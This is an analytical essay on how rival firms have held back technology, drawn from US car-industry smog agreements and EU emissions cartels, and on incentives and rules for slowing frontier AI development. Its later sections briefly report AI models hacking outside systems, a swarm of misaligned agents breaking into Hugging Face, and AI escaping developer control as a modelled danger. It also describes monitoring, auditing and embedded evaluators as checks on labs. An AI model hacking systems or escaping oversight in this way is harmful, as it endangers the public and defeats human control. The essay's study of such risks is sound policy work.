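
No carmaker gave up much by delaying pollution-control devices, because they made cars more expensive without making them faster or better looking. One of the first was a valve that stopped fumes escaping from the crankcase, the source of about a quarter of a car's pollution. It cost buyers $5 to $10, according to TIME's *Autos*. American factories made 8.6 million cars worth more than $17.5 billion in 1966, according to the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). Fitting the valve to all of them would have added at most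 half a per cent to their value.

General Motors found in 1959 that the valve worked. The patent agreement didn't cover crankcases, so General Motors could have offered the valve alone, but the companies extended the agreement to cover them instead. They fitted the valve to 1961 models in California and waited until the 1963 models to fit it everywhere, although General Motors, Ford and American Motors could have done so a year earlier. TIME reported that the companies acted after a cabinet secretary threatened them with legislation.

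Chrysler strained the agreement further. It had developed engine adjustments that reduced exhaust pollution, perhaps as early as 1960. One of its engineers said in 1961 that the rest of the industry would punish Chrysler if it asked California to approve them. A 1962 American Motors letter describes a "veiled threat" from General Motors, which had by far the largest smog research budget and could drown out Chrysler's publicity. Chrysler applied anyway in October 1963. Los Angeles County rewarded it by deciding to buy only Chryslers wherever possible, and took about 1,000 of the adjusted cars in 1964.

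The agreement survived this breach. Ford's president complained in February 1964 that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers", but Chrysler's management told Ford that it wanted to cooperate again. In March the trade association announced that its members aimed to meet California's exhaust standard with their 1967 models. Chrysler went along, although it could have fitted its system to its 1965 models. Ford was secretly preparing for 1966, and an internal memo recommended that the 1967 goal "remain our public posture".

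Companies outside the car industry ended the delay. California law required exhaust controls on all new cars a year after the state approved any two devices. In June 1964 the state approved four, all made by outside companies. Those companies had spent about $20 million developing them, according to TIME. Within two months the carmakers said they could fit exhaust controls to their 1966 models after all. They used their own systems and bought none of the outside companies' devices.

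A grand jury spent 18 months on the case without indicting anyone, according to the US District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The government then brought a civil case in January 1969. The companies denied wrongdoing and settled that October through a *consent decree*, which a court can enforce and which banned agreements to delay pollution devices. The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) kept that ban but allowed the companies to do joint research.

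No court established how much the agreement had slowed progress. Judge Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, dismissed related lawsuits by states and cities. The plaintiffs were not trying to prove any specific delay in development. The clearest delays in the Justice Department's memorandum were to the valve outside California and to exhaust controls. Each lasted about a year, though the states alleged longer delays. The companies may therefore have gained only short delays from well over a decade of cooperation.

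### Diesel cars and trucks in Europe

Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid, AdBlue. Injecting more fluid makes the exhaust cleaner, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed this technology at regular meetings. DieselNet reports that they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and reached a common view of average AdBlue consumption. Each could then be fairly sure that the others would not clean their exhaust much beyond the legal requirement.

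The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) dates this conduct from June 2009 to October 2014. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. It had never before punished a cartel that restricted technical development but didn't fix prices. Volkswagen objected that the Commission was treating technical cooperation as an antitrust violation, according to Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*. The Commission classed the agreement as an infringement "by object", EU Reporter notes, which means that it was illegal whatever its effects.

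The truck makers' agreement was broader. Vestager (2016), in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on decision to fine truck producers €2.93 billion*, traced it to a meeting of senior managers in a Brussels hotel in January 1997. MAN, Daimler, DAF, Iveco and Volvo/Renault, which sold about nine in ten of Europe's medium and heavy trucks, coordinated their list prices, when to introduce the technology for new emission standards, and how much of its cost to pass on to customers. Scania also took part. Senior managers ran the cartel for seven years, and then staff at the companies' German subsidiaries took over, partly by email. It ended when the Commission inspected the companies in 2011.

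The truck makers did not try to avoid the standards themselves, according to The Construction Index, so the law limited how long they could delay. They also profited from coordinating prices, which gave them a reason unrelated to technology to stay in the cartel. The cartel's 14 years are therefore weaker evidence than the two carmakers' agreements of how long firms will hold back a technology.

### Why the agreements lasted

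| | American carmakers | German carmakers | Truck makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much arriving first paid | Little, until Los Angeles County favoured Chrysler | Probably little, since the law required no extra cleaning | Probably little before each standard took effect |
| Number of firms | Four large and seven small | Three groups with five brands | Six |
| Visibility of rivals' work | High, through joint committees and shared data | High, through regular technical meetings | High, through meetings and later emails |
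| Punishment for a breach | Complaints and the threat of hostile publicity | No known case, but rivals could have fitted larger tanks too | No known case, but rivals could have cut prices or moved early too |
| Outside entry | Four device makers, whose approval in 1964 ended a delay | No known case | Little, since the members sold most trucks |

The low reward for being first probably matters most. A carmaker that was the only one to fit a smog device had higher costs than its rivals and usually gained no customers. In 1963 a Ford engineer told an employee of George Cornelius, an inventor of pollution controls, that Ford could not act on exhaust and stay competitive unless General Motors and Chrysler did too. Given these incentives, a company would often wait even without an agreement.

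The American companies still wanted an agreement because one company's progress could create a legal duty for all of them. If Chrysler proved that cleaner cars were practical, the others could no longer tell California that they needed more time. Sharing patents also reduced the reward for an invention, since rivals could use it without paying royalties. Each firm could rely on the others' research and do little of its own, as in a race with an evenly split prize.

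The firms could also see what their rivals were doing. The American engineers met in committees, reported when their companies could be ready, and expected the trade association to review their press releases. This gave them warning before a rival's new cars appeared, though Ford hid its preparations for 1966.

These three agreements are a biased sample, because investigators uncovered them and had little reason to pursue agreements that collapsed within months. They show that rivals can hold back a technology for years, but they are weak evidence of how often such agreements succeed.

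### How leniency breaks an agreement

The Commission learned of the truck cartel from MAN. Under the Commission's *leniency programme*, the first company to reveal a cartel can avoid the whole fine, and later ones can earn reductions by providing evidence. MAN avoided a fine of more than €1.2 billion, according to Vestager. The European Commission (2017) stated that Scania chose not to cooperate and got no reduction. Scania's fine was €881 million, according to Pinsent Masons' *Commission fines Scania €881 million for participation in cartel*.

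A simple game shows why immunity for only the first company is so effective. Suppose that two firms each expect to earn another €0.6 billion from their cartel. If both stay silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that the authorities catch them anyway and fine each of them €1.2 billion. Staying silent together is then worth 0.6 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.36 to each. If one confesses, the cartel ends, the confessor pays nothing and the other pays the full fine. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. Only the size of the fine comes from the truck case. The payoffs, in billions of euros, are:

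| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 0.36, 0.36 | −1.2, 0 |
| A confesses | 0, −1.2 | −0.6, −0.6 |

This is an assurance game. Firm A should stay silent only if it is at least 62.5 per cent sure that firm B will too. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would pay the full fine, so it could never gain by confessing, however little it trusted its rival.

The game also suggests that a cartel is more likely to break when its members are more likely to be caught, or when it has more members. If the chance of being caught rises from 20 to 40 per cent, A needs to be 83 per cent sure that B will stay silent. If that chance is above 50 per cent, A does better by confessing even if it is certain of B's silence. With five rivals, as in the truck cartel, a firm that needs to be 62.5 per cent sure that nobody will confess must be about 91 per cent sure of each rival,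 if it treats their choices as independent.

In the German case, leniency exposed the agreement but apparently did not end it. Daimler received full immunity for disclosing the cartel, according to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*. But Ashurst notes that the conduct had stopped in 2014 and the Commission's inspections took place in 2017. Daimler had also belonged to the truck cartel, where it received a reduced fine instead of full immunity because MAN had confessed first.

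Leniency would not threaten a public slowdown in the same way, because the labs would have no secret agreement to confess. It could even help protect one. A lab that secretly broke a slowdown would need help from engineers and perhaps a cloud company. If the first of them to report the breach were safe from punishment, each would have to worry that another would report it first.

### What carries over to AI

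The AI labs resemble these companies in some ways. There are only a few leading labs, and they could exchange enough information to check on each other. The German carmakers limited tank size, which rivals can measure much more easily than they can predict how clean a future car will be. Labs could similarly limit the computing power used for training, which is easier to check than research progress.

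AI labs would give up far more by waiting than the carmakers did. A better AI model can win a large share of business customers within weeks, whereas a smog device usually sold no extra cars. The carmakers' long restraint is therefore weak evidence that labs could do the same. Chrysler is more relevant, because it broke ranks even though it had much less to gain than a leading lab would.

Secret preparations like Ford's would also be more dangerous in AI, because a lab could immediately use a secretly finished model to speed up its own research. Ford earned nothing from a finished exhaust system until it put the system into cars, where everyone could see it.

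AI developers outside an agreement could put pressure on a slowdown, as independent device makers did on the American carmakers. The device makers needed California's approval to have any effect, because the carmakers wouldn't buy from them. The AI developers could weaken a slowdown without any government's help, because they can sell directly to the labs' customers or give their models away.

The greatest difference is that the carmakers delayed equipment that protected the public, whereas an AI slowdown would delay the source of the danger. Regulators therefore had good reason to break the carmakers' agreements, but governments that accepted the aim of an AI slowdown might help to enforce it. They would still need to check what the labs were delaying. In 1955 a Chrysler vice president defended the carmakers' cooperation as a quicker way to solve a problem of public interest, much as a lab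 might defend a slowdown today. If labs also agreed that none of them would introduce a costly safety measure before the others, they would be doing what the carmakers did.

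## Changing what a lab gains by speeding up

An AI lab gains much more by arriving first than a carmaker did by being first with a smog device, so a lasting slowdown may depend on reducing that gain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a racing lab delays another month only if the benefit is large enough. Most of that threshold comes from the contest for the prize, and the rest comes from the danger that falls on rivals and from discounting. Measures can change a lab's incentive to speed up by shrinking the prize, making labs bear more of the danger, or changing what speed and safety cost.

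### Pledging extraordinary profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. A firm would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It would owe 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world product, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above.

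The pledge to donate part of the winner's prize was mainly meant to spread the benefits of AI, but Bova and colleagues found that it could also make a race safer. They added it to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the labs. The winner donates a share τ of its prize, and *d* measures how much the labs dislike donating. If *d* is 0.3, a lab values a donated dollar at 70 cents.

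After a safe win, the winner's payoff is 1 − *d*τ, and the loser's is lower by η(1 − τ), where η is the enmity. Dividing this gap by the winner's payoff gives the new effective enmity:

η(1 − τ) / (1 − *d*τ).

The table uses the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, and sets *d* at 0.3.

| Share pledged (%) | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
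|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 59 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A pledge of 59 per cent is the smallest that gives full safety, and it is also the leader's preferred pledge. The leader gives up more than half its winnings but no longer has to run a 50 per cent risk of disaster to stay ahead. Bova and colleagues find that labs gain more from a pledge when the race is more dangerous. A leader that is already far enough ahead to be fully safe has no such reason to sign.

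The brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed are too low to have this effect. In their example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060 owes $488 billion, or about 10 per cent. In the table, a share of that size raises the leader's safety only from 0.50 to 0.54. Even a firm that earned all of gross world product would owe less than 47 per cent.

If labs put no value on the causes that receive the money, *d* is 1 and the effective enmity stays at η whatever the pledge, because the donation reduces the value of a safe outcome by the same fraction for the winner and the loser. An ordinary profits tax would also fail if it took the same fraction from every lab. To slow the race, the tax or pledge has to take a larger fraction from the winner than from the others. In Gan's calibration, the winner's bonus would have to shrink by two thirds to cut research from 50 to 8 per cent of computing power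 and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent.

Tan studies a version in which the losing player itself gets a share of the prize. In the earlier example, where each player loses 20 in a disaster, deployment costs 1 and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, eliminating the suicide region requires giving the loser 44 per cent of the prize. If each player loses 100 in a disaster, it requires 49 per cent, so a share fixed before anyone knows how bad a disaster would be could easily be too small.

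A lab could also break any of these promises when the money is due. A lab with transformative AI might be powerful enough to ignore a court, or it could use accounting to avoid paying. A pledge also does little if a rival hasn't signed. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no lab risks being bound alone. Signing costs least early on, when a firm's chance of such profits is still low. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at $649 million for a firm with a 1 per cent chance and $13 billion for one with a 20 per cent chance.

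### Owning part of a rival

Cross-ownership makes a lab's owners lose money when a rival loses the race. In the earlier memoryless race between two firms, each races at a speed of 0.70, and the best joint speed is 0.27. The owners could swap shares so that those who control A hold 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, and those who control B hold the reverse.

When A succeeds, its place gains 1 − *V* and B's loses *V*. A's owners hold 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, so they gain 0.8(1 − *V*) − 0.2*V* and pay 0.8 of the cost of extra speed. Their best speed is 1 − 1.25*V*, and each firm's equilibrium speed is 0.60. A swap of 40 per cent lowers that speed to 0.41, and only an equal split lowers it to 0.27. Small stakes therefore do little to slow the firms. They would also make owners care about the damage a disaster did to the rival's business, which this model of the race leaves out.

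If all the leading labs merge into one, that lab has no rivals to beat or endanger. In Gan's model, a single lab faces only the 0.25 per cent hurdle from discounting, as it would under a common rule. When Gan reduces the number of labs, the remaining ones don't receive the others' computers. But if three labs merged into two of equal size and kept the same total computing power, the extra chips per lab wouldn't change the racing speed in this model, because each lab could reach that speed with a smaller share of its chips.

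Partial mergers are less certain to help. In the first version of Polborn's model, where the player that goes furthest sets the risk, having two rivals can be worse than having any other number. Labs that share owners also have less reason to compete on price. A merged lab still ignores harm to everyone outside it, and has no competitor to limit its power.

### Joint research can speed things up

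Labs can cooperate on research by agreeing how much to do or by sharing what they find. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) showed why the difference matters. In its model, two firms sell the same product, and each does research that lowers its own unit cost by *x* and its rival's by β*x*. The firms then compete in the market.

A's research lowers B's costs through the spillover, but it also makes A a tougher competitor. The second effect is stronger when β is below 0.5, so firms that jointly choose how much research to do will do less than they would separately. When β is above 0.5, they do more.

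The table applies the model's formulas to four arrangements. Each number is the fall in a firm's unit cost, as a percentage of the gap between the starting cost and the highest price any customer would pay. The calculations use *b*γ = 2, where *b* measures how steeply the price falls as sales rise and γ measures how expensive research is.

| | Firms set research separately | Firms set research jointly |
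|---|---|---|
| Findings mostly private (β = 0.1) | 30 | 16 |
| Findings fully shared (β = 1) | 29 | 80 |

Cooperation slows progress much only when the firms plan their research together but keep the results private. If they share all their results but set their budgets separately, each does about half as much research, but costs fall nearly as far as without cooperation because each can also use the other's results. If they share all their results and plan together, progress is more than twice as fast as without cooperation.

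*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) also found that a venture whose members still compete in research lowers technological improvement and raises prices. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) reports that firms that both share information and coordinate investment charge lower prices and earn higher profits than firms that do only one or neither. These results give a competition authority good reasons to approve a venture that does both. But if the research is dangerous, the authority would be approving the fastest arrangement in the table and probably objecting to the slowest.

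None of these models includes a race or a disaster, so the percentages aren't forecasts for AI. Joint ventures may also have helped some firms collude. The economist Sovinsky found that computer and semiconductor makers became 41 per cent less likely to join one after a change in antitrust policy, a result consistent with collusion.

### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace without any speed limit if each immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. They then all work from the same frontier, which changes what each lab gains by speeding up.

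1. A lab's extra research brings every lab's arrival forward by the same amount. It gains no head start, so the contest no longer rewards speed.
2. Each of N equal labs now supplies 1/N of the research that moves the frontier. A little extra research by one lab therefore has 1/N of its former effect on when that lab arrives, and it still adds 1/N of the industry's danger. The lab weighs benefit and danger in the same proportion as the whole industry would.

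The hurdle falls from 8.3 to 0.25 per cent a month, the same level as under a common rule. The American carmakers' royalty-free patents had a similar effect.

This is the strongest result for any measure in the section, but it requires complete and immediate publication. With a one-month lag, a lab could keep a lead of up to a month, which would represent the most progress late in the takeoff. A lab could also keep its best findings private, and an inspector would struggle to prove that an idea was missing from the published record.

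Gan gives all the labs the same arrival date once they share a frontier, but a lab with more chips could turn published findings into a working model first. The formula also averages the labs' research instead of adding it up, so it leaves out the repeated work that sharing could save. If sharing did save work, labs would have to cut their research further to reach the same pace, and publication would speed up progress until they did.

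Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings. Sharing the findings only among domestic labs would require a way to keep them from leaking abroad. In the model, the danger is AI escaping its developers' control, which leaves out people who might use a published method to do harm. A government worried about misuse might reasonably prefer a faster race with fewer participants.

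### Why safety work alone can speed the race

Requiring labs to do more safety research seems less risky than any of this. In Gan's model, it lowers the danger but also makes labs go faster. The table shows the effect of requiring every lab to devote a given share of its computing power to safety.

| Safety share (%) | Racing labs' research share (%) | Chance of catastrophe when racing (%) | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule (%) |
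|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 75 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 75 | 53.6 | 4.1 |

When labs know more about safety, less danger lies ahead, so another month of delay removes less of it. The reward for arriving first is unchanged, so labs stop slowing down sooner. In the model, labs that use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety put the other 75 per cent into capability research and serve no customers. The model ignores customer revenue, which real labs would be reluctant to give up, so 75 per cent is probably too high.

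Better safety methods have a similar effect. If labs learned 25 per cent more from the same safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at an unchanged speed. But racing labs would raise their research share to 61 per cent, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent, and about a quarter of the benefit would be lost. If labs learned 25 per cent less from safety research, they would race at the limit of their computing power, because they would learn too little by waiting to make it worthwhile.

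### Dearer computing power, or a subsidy for one lab

A government could instead raise the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's odds of avoiding a disaster rise with the computing power it uses for safety (elasticity α) and fall as its system's performance rises (elasticity θ). Performance rises with the computing power used for it (elasticity β).

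Suppose α and β are both 0.5, a lab has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 4 to 1), and a higher price makes it halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, the odds improve to 4.8 to 1, or 83 per cent, because the less capable system is easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, they worsen to 3.4 to 1, or 77 per cent, because the cut in safety spending outweighs that benefit. With identical labs, a higher price makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues checked this by solving many numerical cases. They assumed values of θ instead of measuring it, so it isn't known whether a tax on chips would make AI more or less safe.

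The same paper also studies subsidizing one lab's computing power. If that power becomes cheap enough, rivals practically can't compete, so the lab can make its system almost perfectly safe. A smaller subsidy can make matters worse, since it may encourage the lab to spend more on performance while its rivals still have a chance. Even the large subsidy works only if the lab wants to beat its rivals and doesn't also value reaching advanced AI sooner in itself.

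Subsidising the more careful lab can also backfire. If that lab thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as its rival does, the subsidy can drive the rival to cut corners to keep up. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues solved, subsidising the less careful lab was safer, because that lab then felt less pressure and its cautious rival gave up little safety in response.

### Making labs pay for the danger

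Liability makes a lab count the harm a disaster would do to others, which it now leaves out of its calculation. In Tan's example with a prize of 5, a player gets −1 by deploying and −4 by letting its rival deploy. Since a disaster has a 20 per cent chance, a liability of 15 would lower the payoff from deploying by 3, to −4, and remove the reason to be first. To prevent deployment whenever the prize is too small to benefit the two players jointly, the liability has to be 40, twice what each would lose in the disaster.

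No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to order the payment. Tan therefore proposes that a lab deposit the money before deployment and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. The deposit could be smaller than Tan's formula implies. Under the formula, a lab pays only if its system proves unsafe, but a lab that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose its deposit. A certain loss of 8 would deter it as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing 40. The main weakness would then be that a developer would keep its deposit if a dangerous system were certified as safe.

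Whether liability or shrinking the prize slows labs more depends on the danger. In Gan's main case, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, removing the contest slows labs more than full liability, which makes them count all the danger they add. If that chance is 25 per cent, full liability slows them more, lowering research to 3.1 per cent of computing power, while removing the contest leaves it at 5.2 per cent.

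A *Pigouvian tax* charges for harm to others as it occurs. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes one on deals in which labs share computing power, data or findings, because these deals bring deployment closer. An intermediary would arrange the deals and spend the fees on safety research. Suppose a system due in eight years has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and that this chance falls by about a fifth with each year of waiting. A deal that brings deployment forward by a month would then raise the chance by about 0.34 percentage points. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the fee should be about $34 billion.

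Kapelko expects large labs to gain far more from a deal than any reasonable fee, but at this price they might well arrange it privately. The plan also fails if too much of the safety research it funds makes AI more capable. Each deal then speeds up the race both directly and through the research, so arranging more deals makes things worse.

Taxing or punishing all risky development could deter risks worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models teams that can work 1.5 times as fast by ignoring safety. If the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, the teams are collectively better off taking it, so a penalty lowers their welfare. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they take the risk even though they would all be better off working safely. Above 78 per cent, they choose safety without a penalty.

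Since a regulator may not know the risk, Han and colleagues propose punishing only teams that promise to be safe and then cheat. In their simulations, this prevents most of the harm from over-regulation, because teams that make no promise can still take risks. But a setback in their model destroys only the risk-taker's own gains. If it could also destroy other teams' gains, regulators would most need to penalize the teams that refused to promise.

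### The measures compared

| Measure | Incentive it alters | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall pledge | Makes winning less valuable compared with losing | Proposed rates are too low, and a powerful winner might not pay |
| Cross-ownership | Makes owners share a rival's losses | Small stakes do little, and large ones weaken competition on price |
| Merger of the leading labs | Ends the contest between them | Leaves outside rivals and one very powerful company |
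| Joint venture that sets speed | Makes each lab count the harm its research does to the others | Speeds up research if findings spread easily |
| Joint venture that only shares findings | Lets each lab rely on the others' research | Progress hardly slows, because each lab uses all the results |
| Immediate publication of all findings | Removes the head start | Labs can hide findings, and foreign rivals and criminals can use them |
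| More or cheaper safety research | Lowers the danger at each level of capability | Labs respond by going faster |
| Dearer computing power | Raises the cost of both speed and safety | Can reduce safety work more than it reduces danger |
| Subsidy for one lab | Relieves that lab of competition | A moderate subsidy can make the race more dangerous |
| Liability or a deposit | Charges a lab for danger it creates | Labs cannot cover a global disaster, and certificates can be wrong |
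| Fee on shared research | Charges for bringing deployment forward | Labs deal privately, or the funded research adds capability |
| Penalty for all risky development | Makes unsafe speed less profitable | Can stop risks worth taking when the danger is low |

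## Judging the pledges and proposed rules for American labs

By December 2026 Anthropic had slowed part of its work, six companies had signed a safety agreement at the White House, and members of Congress had introduced a bill on the most advanced AI systems. None of these steps limits how fast the American labs as a group can develop AI. For such a limit to last, it would have to cover every lab that could race. A lab would also have to gain little by breaking it, or its rivals would have to discover the violation and respond before the gain became permanent.

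### What one lab can do alone

Anthropic used to promise to hold back any model whose dangers it couldn't yet guard against. It weakened that pledge in February 2026, and whether it holds back now depends partly on what its rivals are doing. In June it said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

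A lab with these preferences is in an assurance game. The old promise was worded more firmly, but rivals have little reason to believe that a lab will stop alone if it would lose most of its business. The conditional promise is easier to believe, but it can't start a slowdown, because a lab that makes it will wait for someone else to go first. Anthropic also described what it expects to do, which is weaker than a commitment.

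In November Anthropic unilaterally slowed one part of its work, delaying the *pretraining* of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No accident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

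In its reply to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A lab can continue smaller experiments while a large training run waits, so research hardly slows. Amodei could still be right that the delay is expensive, since a model that reaches customers six weeks late loses six weeks of sales.

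The contest model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough estimate of the effects of a delay. If Anthropic reached the end of the takeoff six weeks later than two otherwise equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to 31 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 74 per cent. If it arrived only two or three days later, both changes would be smaller than 0.2 percentage points. These estimates leave out the benefit of better-protected weights, which may be the best reason for the delay.

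Even much greater restraint by one lab would achieve far less than a rule for all labs. Gan models three labs, limiting one to a low share of computing power for capability research and letting the other two respond. The restrained lab's chance of winning can be calculated from Gan's formulas.

| Restrained lab's research share (%) | Rivals' research share (%) | Restrained lab's chance of winning (%) | Chance of catastrophe (%) | Chance of catastrophe if all three labs kept to the same share (%) |
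|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no restraint) | 50 | 33 | 75 | 75 |
| 10 | 46 | 19 | 68 | 52 |
| 5 | 44 | 14 | 65 | 40 |
| 0.06 | 35 | 1 | 57 | 6 |

In the last row, the restrained lab gives up almost all chance of winning the prize and achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

When one lab slows down, its rivals slow down a little too, but only if the prize for winning is large enough. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a disaster and more reason to be careful. But in a field of several labs, an extra month of speed also raises their odds of winning by more than it did before, which encourages them to go faster. With three labs, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down only if the winner's bonus is more than three times what every surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. With five labs, the bonus must be more than 15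 times that amount, and below that level the rivals speed up.

Amodei thinks a lab's example spreads in a way this model leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for a practice that requires little sacrifice, like publishing a safety method, but less so for going slowly, because a slower lab can lose customers within weeks and its best researchers may prefer to work on the strongest models.

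### An agreement on safety without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Each company agreed to set up four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes from the text:

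1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

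The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

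The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. A signatory could double its capability research without violating the accord, and in Gan's model a lab gains exactly as much from speeding up as it did before the accord. The audits can still lower the danger by making safety work more effective, although racing labs would lose part of that benefit by going faster.

Labs wouldn't learn much about their rivals from the audits either. The outside auditor checks safety controls and reports to the audited company's own board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

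The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an auditor with the same warning could take it to directors who don't run the company. That makes an accident less likely but gives no competitor a reason to slow down.

The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Gan observes that such a law would require the four layers but still let each lab choose its speed.

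### Evaluators inside the labs

The lab leaders argued with one another for about three weeks before the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and the July break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

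Amodei proposed to begin with *embedded evaluators*, outside experts from organisations such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They would have the same kind of access as employees and would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with evaluators.

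Evaluators inside a lab would do more than anything else the labs have proposed to shorten the lag before rivals learn of a breach, because they could see a training run start. If only Anthropic has them, OpenAI can confirm that Anthropic has slowed, which would be enough to start a slowdown if OpenAI preferred to slow down in response. But Anthropic can't use them to confirm that OpenAI is still slow six months later. The evaluators also have no limit to check against until the labs agree on one, and they lack a bank supervisor's power to order changes. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every leading lab, and his second step is for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".

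### A wait before a new model builds the next one

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the most advanced work. The most specific speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

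The wait would add less time than Amodei hopes for. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. There, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

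A four-month delay would still be worth having. In Gan's model, halving every lab's research share delays the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 per cent. The two models slow research in different ways, so this is only a rough guide to what that delay would achieve.

The waiting period has some advantages as a rule for labs. An evaluator with an employee's access can see whether researchers are using the new model, and can answer yes or no without revealing how good it is. If every lab waits equally long, none falls behind the others by waiting. The waiting period also delays the point at which a secretly trained model starts to speed up research, which is when a hidden lead becomes most dangerous.

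But a lab that broke the rule would gain two or three months' use of its best model for research, and could gain the same again with the next generation. The rule also applies only to a "much stronger" model. Unless the rule counted the total improvement since the last wait, a lab could avoid waiting by training a series of slightly stronger models.

### What a breach would have to cost

Rules that rely on evaluators and waiting periods need some consequence for labs that break them. In Gan's model, each lab chooses its speed only once, so nobody can respond to a breach, and a voluntary pledge on speed collapses. At the pace set by the common rule, a lab that gained a month on its rivals would raise its expected payoff by 2.75 per cent through earlier arrival and better odds of winning, while the added danger would lower it by only 0.08 per cent.

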